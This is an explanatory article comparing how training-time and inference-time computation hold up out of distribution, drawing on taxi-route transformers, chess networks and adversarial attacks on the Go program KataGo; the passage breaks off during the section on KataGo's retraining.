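# Whether training-time and inference-time computation generalize differently out of distribution

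## Computation in training, computation at inference, and unfamiliar situations

A neural network uses computation during training and at inference. In training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. At inference, the trained network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, normally without changing its weights. Developers can use more computation in training to get better weights, or at inference to let the network work longer on each input. It is an open question whether skill gained in one of these ways holds up better than skill gained in the other when inputs are unlike the training data. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, and they call the change between training conditions and conditions of use distribution shift.

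For most of the past decade, AI improved mainly because developers ran larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, attributes more of the recent gains to refinements after the initial training and to extra computation at inference.

Developers first train a language model, a network that produces text one small piece at a time, to predict a very large body of text. They then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer.

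The oldest way to use extra computation at inference is tree search. A program lists its possible actions and what could follow from each, several steps ahead, then compares the outcomes before choosing one. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. Language models do something less structured. They write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model uses what it has already written as input for what it writes next, so with a longer trace, the model does more rounds of computation with the same weights.

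The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, then ground, then drowned. A model without a reasoning trace answered "sugar cube" and then fitted the clues to that answer. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and answered with a coffee bean.

### Direct and amortized optimization

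Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* borrows two names for this contrast from statistics. A direct optimizer searches for the best response to each situation when it meets it. An amortized optimizer has already learned, from many situations and their solutions, a function that maps a new situation straight to an answer. It is called amortized because the large amount of computation needed to learn the function is spread over all its later uses, each of which takes very little.

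Millidge took the formulas from statistical inference, where the task is to find a parameter $\theta$ that accounts for a piece of data $x$:

$$\theta^{*}_{\text{direct}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta;x)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\big]$$

$$\theta^{*}_{\text{amortized}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[L(\theta^{*},f_{\phi}(x))\big]$$

Here $\arg\min$ is the value that makes the quantity after it as small as possible, KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a set $D$ of solved problems. The function $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

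Commenters objected to the notation. The direct formula compares a distribution over $\theta$ with a joint distribution over $x$ and $\theta$, and it minimizes over $\theta$ when it should minimize over the parameters of $q$. The mismatch between distributions is harmless because the two versions differ only by a constant when $x$ is fixed. The amortized formula optimizes the weights $\phi$ but calls the result $\theta^{*}$, which already stands for the solutions in the data. One commenter also asked why the definition involves statistical inference at all, when Millidge's verbal description is about choosing actions.

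A clean version keeps the problem, the answer and the weights apart. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes $x$ for the problem, $y$ for a candidate answer and $f(y;x)$ for the cost of that answer on that problem. Direct optimization is then

$$y^{\star}(x)\in\arg\min_{y}\ f(y;x)$$

or, in words, choose the best answer for this input. Amortized optimization chooses weights $\theta$ for a network $\hat y_\theta$ so that its answers lie as close as possible, on average, to the known best ones:

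$$\theta^{\star}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\ \lVert y^{\star}(x)-\hat y_{\theta}(x)\rVert^{2}$$

After training, the answer to a new problem is $\hat y_{\theta^{\star}}(x)$, which is computed without any minimization. Squared distance suits numerical answers, but chess moves or sentences need a different measure of error. Amos also gives a variant that needs no solved examples, in which training minimizes the average cost $f(\hat y_\theta(x);x)$ of the network's own answers. Reinforcement learning is closer to this variant because it has scores but often no solutions.

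The distribution of training problems, $p(x)$, appears only in the amortized formula. Weights that do very well on average over $p(x)$ are not guaranteed to do well on a problem that $p(x)$ almost never produces. The direct formula contains no average, so a problem cannot be out of distribution for it in the same sense. But it does depend on $f$, which must itself be specified or learned. It also assumes that the search finds the minimum, which no computer could do in a game like Go by checking every line of play.

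People use amortized solvers because they run so quickly. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 statistical problems that an ordinary optimizer needed 8 seconds to solve equally well. Amos says amortization tends to work when the range of problems is narrow, and that learned solvers typically cannot match the accuracy of standard ones. When answers are quick to check, a system can pass the learned answers that fail the check to an ordinary solver.

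Most strong systems combine computation in training with computation at inference. Millidge's example is the Go program AlphaGo, which runs a tree search guided by a learned policy that proposes promising moves and a learned value function that estimates how good a position is, so the search need not play every line to the end. AlphaGo searches afresh for each move, but the objective it optimizes is partly a product of training. Amos warns about this arrangement in robot control, where an optimizer that optimizes heavily against a learned value estimate is very likely to find actions that score very well on the estimate but fail on the real machine.

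Millidge treats chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization. That description fits the coffee bean trace, which lists and compares candidates, but it fits less well when a trace is a routine calculation with nothing to search over.

### A courier and a closed bridge

Suppose a courier has memorized 100 routes, one for each regular delivery. Thirty of the routes cross the same bridge, and the bridge closes. Every delivery can still be made by another route, but the courier keeps to the memorized ones and fails to make 30 deliveries.

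A second courier memorizes no routes and plans every trip from a map. If the map shows the closure, this courier never fails. If the map is from last month and doesn't show the closure, this courier picks the same 30 routes over the bridge as the first courier and also fails 30 times.

Search depends on having the right map and the right goal. This is often an advantage, because one correction to the map fixes all 30 trips, while the first courier has to relearn 30 routes. But someone has to correct the map, and the goal can also go out of date. If customers start to care more about unbroken eggs than about speed, a planner with a perfect map and the old goal will still take the cobbled shortcut.

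The count also depends on what happens at the barrier. A planner with the old map can cross out the bridge when it gets there, search again from that point and still reach the destination, though late. The first courier has no stored route that starts at the barrier, unless its training included one.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment similar to the courier's case. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next turn of a Manhattan taxi ride from its origin, destination and turns so far. The training data included no map. They trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with some noise in the street lengths, and a third on random routes between two points. For pairs of origins and destinations absent from training, 96 to 99 percent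 of the models' routes were valid.

The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a valid route to the destination. The streets all stayed open, but the detours took the taxi to places the model's own turns would not have. The table gives the percentage of valid routes at each detour rate.

| What the system had | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
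|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| The true map | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

None of the three trained models runs an explicit search, so the gap between 0 and 97 percent lies entirely within amortized computation. The random walks took the model through many unusual places, which made a forced detour much less unfamiliar to it. The random-walk model was also much larger than the shortest-path model and saw about 30 times as many routes, which complicates the comparison. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy-path model was just as large as the random-walk model and its performance still collapsed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds that the original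 study went through its training data only once, and that performance on this task generally has not settled by then. Some of the fragility may therefore come from stopping training early.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from having recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current position from that activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they replaced the internal position with a neighboring one, the model's next turn fit the new position in 93 percent of 200 test scenes, so the model does use this information to choose its turns.

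Out of distribution, the model loses track of its location. Training rides began 9 moves from their destination, while the median in one of the tests was 32. Late in a long ride, with the goal still far off, the signal for the current intersection weakens, signals for other intersections interfere, and the model makes a turn that would have been legal at another intersection. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

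So weights can hold something better than a list of routes. A model like this resembles a courier who has a good map but misreads the street signs. The models that learned from shortest paths are more like the courier with memorized routes, because Beckmann and colleagues, using the same method, could reliably read the position of only 13 to 17 percent of intersections.

### Five kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers changes that have little in common, and a system can survive one and fail another.

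The mildest case is new inputs of a known kind, where the task stays the same but the examples are unusual. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives an example. A model learned to build binary search trees, which are branching structures that keep items in sorted order. It trained on trees with one degree of lopsidedness and then had to build trees with others. The taxi detours are another example, since the streets and the destination stayed the same.

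Longer problems are a different challenge because small errors can accumulate over more steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) creates this shift with letter puzzles. One operation moves the first letter of a string to the end, so applying it twice turns APPL into PLAP. A model trained on four letters and two operations can then be given five letters, or a different number of operations. The length of the string and the number of operations are separate kinds of length, and a system might handle only one of them.

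A puzzle can combine known operations in a new way without being longer than the puzzles a model has practiced. Suppose a model has practiced moving the first letter twice in a row, and has also practiced replacing every letter with the next in the alphabet twice in a row. A puzzle that requires one move and one replacement is a new combination, but its length and both operations are familiar. A puzzle that requires an operation not in the model's training is harder still, because the model can't produce that operation by rearranging the ones it knows.

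When the rules or goals change, the input may look ordinary even though the right answer is different. A request to deliver a parcel across the river, for example, is worded the same the day after the bridge closes as the day before. More practice on the old routes would only make a memorizing system more confident in its mistake. A planner can adapt, but only if its map or its stated goal is updated to reflect the change.

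The last kind of unfamiliar input is one chosen by an opponent. A model's average performance on training problems is weak evidence of how it will do against someone looking for its worst case, which may be a position that would hardly ever come up by accident. In the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues repeated the detours but forced the model to take the legal turn it ranked lowest. At the 75 percent rate, 51 percent of the random-walk model's routes were valid, compared with 74 percent under random detours.

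### Three measures of holding up

Researchers who call one system more robust than another may mean that it scores higher after a shift or that its score drops less. Suppose system A scores 95 percent on familiar problems and 70 percent after a shift, while system B goes from 60 to 55. A still scores higher after the shift, but it drops 25 points and B drops only 5. The score after the shift usually matters more to someone choosing a system to use. The drop is more informative about how far the skill depended on familiar conditions, but a poor system can also have a small drop. Random guessing, for example, is as accurate after a shift as before it. The tree-building study reports that its fine-tuned model scored higher than the original model on every distribution it tried, but this result doesn't establish how much the fine-tuned model's score dropped.

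The third measure is how well anyone could have forecast either number beforehand. The shortest-path and random-walk taxi models both scored 99 percent on ordinary routes, but when detours replaced half the turns, the shortest-path model scored 0 percent and the random-walk model 97. Checking whether individual next turns were legal would not have predicted this difference either, because nearly all were legal for both models. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether each model allowed different continuations from different places, and the random-walk model scored far higher. The internal position readings of Beckmann and colleagues separate the models in the same way. These results suggest that forecasting is possible with the right measurement, although both groups designed theirs for a world with a known and complete map.

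A system can perform badly and still fail predictably. Anyone with the list of 100 routes can count the 30 that use the bridge and name the deliveries that will fail if it closes. A courier who failed 15 times with no pattern would have a better score, but a business might find those failures harder to plan around.

Millidge expected amortized systems to do well on this third measure. Their error on familiar data falls along smooth curves as developers add data and computation, and Millidge argued that, at least in theory, developers should be able to describe precisely how the systems will behave out of distribution before deploying them. A commenter doubted that this follows from the curves. More scale will presumably reduce mistakes on unfamiliar data, but nobody can list all the possible unfamiliar datasets, so curves for familiar data may not show by how much. The taxi results favor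 the commenter, at least to the extent that equal scores on familiar routes went with very different scores off them.

### Why the comparison is hard to make

The courier story makes a big simplification by treating planning as a procedure that anybody can apply to any map. This is about right for a chess program with hand-written search code, but a language model's reasoning is itself learned. Developers spend extra computation in training so that the model becomes better at writing useful traces. Its weights encode how it breaks up a problem and when it checks a step or gives up on an approach. When a trace goes wrong on an unfamiliar problem, the cause may be too little computation at inference, or habits of reasoning that suited the training problems but don't suit this one. A network may also have learned to do some planning internally, without writing a trace.

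Inference-time computation can also feed into training through distillation, which trains a network to give directly the answers that a slower search or reasoning process found. This is the amortized formula with a direct optimizer supplying the solutions $y^{\star}(x)$, and Amos considers that kind of training best suited to distillation. Developers also use the word more broadly for any training of a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning from its R1 model to train other models, including DeepSeek-V3, which acquired much of R1's ability in mathematics and coding. Some researchers have needed only about 1,000 examples for such training.

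How a student handles unfamiliar situations depends partly on whether it copies a planner's answers or the method that produced them. An apprentice driver who memorizes the planner's routes can make the deliveries at once but is stuck when a bridge closes. One who has studied how the planner worked out the routes may be able to plan a new one, though perhaps only in neighborhoods like those in the lessons. Both apprentices are products of training, and their deliveries on an ordinary day would look the same.

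Comparing a model that reasons with a different model that answers at once therefore mixes several effects, because the two usually differ in their training as well as in what they do at inference. Running one model with and without its extra computation is cleaner, since the weights stay the same. This measures what the extra computation adds for that network on that particular shift. It doesn't show whether the same computation would have helped more if used in training, and a model trained on the assumption that it could always reason first may do unusually badly when it has to answer at once.

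## Chess networks without search on unfamiliar positions

Chess offers a large-scale test of a student network that copies a planner's answers. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that combines tree search with a small neural network for scoring positions, as the planner. They had it label about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, then trained transformers to reproduce the labels without searching.

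In each position $s$, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move $a$ and estimated $Q^{\mathrm{SF}}(s,a)$, the percentage chance of winning after that move. The best move is then

$$a^{\mathrm{SF}}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\ Q^{\mathrm{SF}}(s,a)$$

This corresponds to the solution $y^{\star}(x)$ in the amortized formula. A position has about 30 legal moves, so each label took about 1.5 seconds of search, and labeling the whole set would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years. One kind of student learns to predict the score of each move, then plays the move with the highest prediction. Another learns only to predict the best move (behavioral cloning). When both were trained on the same number of examples, the score predictor was about 250 rating points stronger, probably because its labels contained more information.

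The largest score predictor, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Against other programs it reached 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit used to label the training data, reached 2713. A player rated 200 Elo points higher can expect to score about 76 percent. Memorized positions can't explain the result, because almost every game soon reaches a position absent from the training data.

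In won positions, the network tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game, so when its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 percent, the researchers let Stockfish confirm this and choose the move. The network switched plans because Ruoss and colleagues had labeled every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning and had broken ties arbitrarily, so its training did not favor a mate in three over a mate in five.

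They also measured how much search adds to fixed weights, using Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose network learned by playing against itself. Playing the network's first choice of move earned a tournament rating of 2292, and adding 400 steps of tree search raised it to 2858. These ratings come from ordinary chess, so they don't show whether search adds more or less in unfamiliar positions.

Leela's network may also do some planning internally. Erik Jenner, Stuart Russell and their coauthors concluded that it represents future best moves and relies on them in some positions. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes their interpretation of the evidence.

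### Keeping the rules

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a behavioral-cloning network of 270 million weights on the same data, after removing the 0.43 percent with positions that can arise only through promotion. Promotion turns a pawn that reaches the far end of the board into another piece, usually a queen. In the removed positions, one side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same color. The network read the board as text and picked one of 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevented it from picking an illegal one.

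The table gives its results in percent. The puzzles come from Lichess and generally have a single good move. The Chess960 variant shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorized openings much less useful. The crowded boards hold two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
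|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Familiar game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The network made only four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles. All four involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to check. The network made legal moves in the other 338 puzzle positions with a pin.

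Chess rules may transfer so well because they apply piece by piece. A knight moves the same way whether the board holds two knights or fifteen. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found that most attention heads in a different chess network, which relate one square to another, each followed the movement of one type of piece. These patterns changed little between positions, even when that piece was no longer on the board.

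How well a network learns the rules of chess depends on its training data. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small networks to name the best move and tested them on new checkmate puzzles. A network trained on 13 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5 percent of the time, compared with only 28.3 percent for one trained on about 55,000 positions from games between versions of Stockfish. The training sets differed in both size and kind, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The training target also matters. When Ruoss and colleagues used their score predictor to choose among all moves, legal or not, it picked a legal one at most 10.5 percent of the time, because it had never been trained to score illegal moves.

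### Adapting the strategy

Mészáros and colleagues also entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which still search but with added noise. In standard chess it scored 61 percent and came third of six, with a rating 88 points above the tournament average. In Chess960 it scored 36 percent and came fifth, with a rating 110 points below average. In Horde, a variant with a different goal, it scored 15 percent and came last, with a rating 350 points below average.

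Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the drop can't come from bad opening moves by the network. The network seems to have had trouble with the middlegames that result from shuffled starting positions. It was also inflexible in the opening. From 959 Chess960 starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares 72 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for Stockfish.

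Ruoss and colleagues had already found a large drop with a much smaller score predictor, which had 9 million weights. It was rated 2054 in standard blitz, a fast form of chess, and 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. They concluded that the shift was too great for their models.

On Lichess, the network trained by Mészáros and colleagues had nearly the same rating in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571), though it reached only 1178 in Horde. The researchers suggest that the gap between standard chess and Chess960 nearly disappeared because human opponents also rely on memorized openings and so play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

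That is plausible, but the ratings are uncertain. The standard and Chess960 ratings are based on 100 games each, and humans played 57 percent of the Chess960 games but 14 percent of the standard ones. The network scored 30 percent in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would normally correspond to a rating near 1900. Stockfish's developers warn in their FAQ that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare and that small samples give large errors. The same warning applies to the smaller network's 515-point drop. None of these opponents had trained to find the networks' weaknesses.

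The tournaments are better evidence because the same five opponents played both standard chess and Chess960. But Chess960 wasn't new to those opponents, since Stockfish's developers added Chess960 positions to the training data for its scoring network in version 15.1, and the tournament used version 17. The result therefore shows that the student network, to which Chess960 positions were new, did worse in Chess960 than in standard chess against a search engine whose scoring network had been trained on both.

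### Stockfish as teacher and examiner

Stockfish both produced the labels and graded the answers, so a network could get credit for copying one of Stockfish's mistakes. Grading by agreement can also be too harsh. When Mészáros and colleagues gave 100 familiar game positions to a newer version of Stockfish with a deeper search, it matched the original labels on only 63. The network's 56.3 percent on such positions is therefore close to the rate of agreement between two versions of Stockfish.

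Opening positions often have several good moves, so the 22.7 percent for Chess960 starts is weak evidence of bad play. The top-ten figure is weak evidence of good play, because a starting position has at most 20 legal moves and a player choosing at random would pick a top-ten move at least half the time.

On the crowded boards, the network did no better than chance. By a rough count, White typically has 60 or 70 legal moves, so a random move would be in the top ten about 15 percent of the time. The network's move was in the top ten 13.8 percent of the time. Yet White has so many extra pieces that a large share of the legal moves probably win, and the training labels did not distinguish a fast mate from a slow one. A network could therefore pick a winning move nearly every time and still rarely match Stockfish's first choice. Playing the games out would show whether the network was playing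 badly or just winning more slowly.

The puzzles avoid most of this difficulty, since any move but the right one makes the position considerably worse. On them, the network's agreement fell by only 2.8 points, and the share it solved from start to finish fell from 58.8 to 54.7 percent. Stockfish found the first move in 99.2 percent of the unfamiliar puzzles. So the network kept nearly all of its skill under this mild shift, but was still far weaker than the search it had learned from.

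*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 conference version, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited". That summary is fair, although the size of the strategic failure depends heavily on the measure.

### Searching for the wrong goal

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has. Standard Stockfish can't play this game, however long it searches, because it looks for checkmate and White has no king to mate.

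The network made legal moves 96 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, about four in five games of 40 moves would contain an illegal move. It won 76 of 500 games against weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports many chess variants, with 31 wins as White and 45 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 as Black, but their table of results and the overall score of 15 percent both fit 76 as the total. They also write that as Black it learned that captures are good. But its weights were fixed, and captures are usually good in standard chess too, so a habit from standard chess happened to suit the new goal.

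Search did far better once someone had programmed the right rules and goal, and even the weakest Fairy-Stockfish finished ahead of the network. According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength* page, the engine usually plays at master level without any adaptation, even in variants that users have just invented.

An engine's method of scoring positions may also have to change with the game. In *Evolutionary Transfer Learning for Dragonchess*, O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues (2026) applied Stockfish's scoring rules directly to a three-dimensional chess variant and found them inadequate. The program improved significantly after an automatic procedure tuned the rules for the new game. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan compared 11 strategic features across seven variants and found that six helped in some games and hurt in others. Agents reliably did worse when they started from a strategy learned in a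 game with the opposite goal.

Bad evaluations can mislead a search even in ordinary chess. Monroe and Chalmers describe a drawn position from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated it as winning by a wide margin. Their network, without searching, gave a draw a 76 percent chance and assigned 93 percent probability to the only move that saved the game. This is one handpicked position, and Stockfish is much stronger overall, but it shows that computation at inference can't always make up for a poor evaluation.

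### Language models that reason about chess

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) explains that the code in an ordinary chess program tracks the board and guarantees legal moves. A language model has to track the board and choose legal moves itself. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested several models on well-known openings and on boards with randomly placed pieces. With little or no reasoning, every GPT model they tried made illegal moves on at least 70 percent of the random boards. Leela, which had two seconds to search each position, made none.

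Pleiss and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with more reasoning. They scored each move by how much worse it was than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted illegal moves as 1,000. More reasoning cut the average loss from about 51 to 12 on well-known openings and from about 846 to 299 on random boards, so the loss on random boards went from 16 to 25 times the loss on openings. They concluded that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

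The same numbers can also be read more favorably, since the absolute gap shrank by almost two thirds. Ratios can also mislead when the loss on familiar positions is close to zero. Leela's average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the types of position, a ratio of about 14. By that measure, it is nearly as fragile as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, even though its worst average loss was about the same as that model's best.

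External checks help a model make legal moves more than they help it find good ones. Tang gave a general language model up to ten tries at each puzzle position. With feedback that listed the legal moves and reported when a move was weak, the share of positions with a legal answer rose from 50.8 to 95.3 percent, but the share with a correct answer rose from 2.0 to only 21.2 percent, even though the chess engine Stockfish checked the moves.

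In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested language models on the same positions under standard rules and under those of atomic chess, where a capture also destroys the pieces around it. They chose 200 positions in which the best standard move is a severe blunder under atomic rules, and told the models which rules applied. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under atomic rules as under standard ones. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. In some traces, the model correctly worked out why the new rule made a move bad, then played it anyway.

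## A Go program that searches and still loses to odd play

In Go, unlike in the chess tests, researchers have trained opponents to exploit a particular program. These opponents beat programs that use search and normally play far better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

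### How KataGo chooses a move

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines tree search with a policy and a value function. It learned both by playing against itself. The policy was trained to predict the moves that tree search favored, and the value function was trained to predict the results of the games, so the policy is a distilled version of the search.

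Each step of the search, called a visit, walks down the tree of possible continuations from the current position and adds one new position at the end. When the walk is at a position $x$ with KataGo to move, it continues to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value function over $c$ and every position the search has explored beyond it, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move. $S$ is the number of positions explored from a given point onward, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have scored well so far, and the second favors moves that the policy gives high probability but the search has rarely tried. On the other player's turns, the search favors low averages instead. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the move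 it has explored most.

The search computes exactly which position each move leads to, unlike a planner that has to learn how its environment works. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result. But most lines stop long before that, and the value function scores the position where they stop.

By Wang and colleagues' estimates, the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move.

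### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a much smaller network to beat it. Like KataGo, this opponent had a policy, a value function and a tree search, which used 600 visits per move. The search used KataGo's own policy to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. They began training against early versions of KataGo. As the opponent improved, they moved to later versions and gave them more search.

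The first opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. KataGo passed while apparently far ahead, the opponent passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules used, a few of the opponent's stones denied KataGo most of its territory. When KataGo searched with 32 visits, the opponent could no longer exploit it. The losing line is only two passes long and ends the game, so even a small search can replace the network's estimate with the true result.

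The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another opponent, which wins by capturing a ring of stones. It places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10. The opponent started the inner group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

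The table gives the opponent's results. All rows use the same KataGo weights, but only some include the rule against early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

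The last two figures are rough because each comes from 50 games. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, about 69 to 91 percent and about 58 to 84 percent, overlap heavily. The fall from about 97 percent is still clear, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The opponent is a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its training used 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's, and most of what it learned seems useful only against programs like KataGo. Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on the same server. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

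Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, had used a similar method on a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. They trained an opponent against the copy with one simulation per move (a simulation is much the same as a visit), then raised the number in steps to 800. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent won 90 percent of games against the copy without search and 65 percent against the copy with 800 simulations. They estimate that the copy with 800 simulations played at a level between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

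Timbers and colleagues also compared two copies that differed only in how their value functions had been trained. The stronger copy won about 77 percent of the games between them but was easier to exploit. Opponents trained without the gradual increase in search beat it about 40 percent of the time and beat the weaker copy about 20 percent of the time.

### Why more search helps slowly

Rings are out of distribution for KataGo only in the sense that they rarely came up when it played itself. The rules, board and goal are the same as in training. To check that the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but both had the same best move and winner. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested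 that the network passes information around the ring but can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe.

A search that stops before the capture repeats this error. Suppose KataGo plays Black and has a ring in danger. Black can save the ring now and win, or gain a few points elsewhere, after which White can capture the ring whatever Black does. The value function gives Black a 97 percent chance of winning after the saving move, because that move looks unnecessary, and 99 percent after the move elsewhere. The estimate stays at 99 percent until White captures the ring, then drops to 1 percent.

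Suppose Black's move elsewhere is move 1 and the capture comes on move 6. A search five moves deep finds only scores of 99 percent after the move elsewhere, so it chooses that move. Examining more positions at the same depth adds more scores of 99 percent. A search six moves deep reaches the capture and switches to the saving move. If the search considers four moves on every turn, it has $4^6=4{,}096$ lines of play to examine. A trap that takes eight moves would require examining $4^8=65{,}536$ lines, 16 times as many.

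KataGo's real search is selective and can follow one line much further than others, but the policy and value function determine which lines it follows. If the policy gives White's capturing moves a low probability, and the value function detects no danger until the last of them, the search will seldom try them. Averaging the positions' scores also delays the search's response to danger. If the search has already explored 1,000 positions that score 99 percent after the move elsewhere, it must find 21 that score 1 percent before the average drops below 97 percent.

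Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needed to find a winning move. They took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an earlier version of the opponent, and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 5,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions. With 50,000 it did so in five, and with 500,000 in eight. More search helped, though slowly, and half a million visits is feasible on good hardware.

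The final version of the opponent, which had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, was harder to defend against and set longer traps. In 25 of the games won by the earlier version, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with one million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

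Search may help even less than the opponent's falling win rates suggest. The opponent predicted KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy alone, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. At one million visits, KataGo won nine of 50 games, and in five of those the opponent made a mistake after reaching a winning position. When Wang and colleagues let the opponent simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five, although one required 100,000 simulated visits for each KataGo reply.

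### Retraining and a different architecture

If the error is in the weights, more training could remove it. Wu began to retrain KataGo in December 2022, starting about 0.08 percent of its practice games from ring positions. Within months, the original opponent almost never won against it. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the retrained KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

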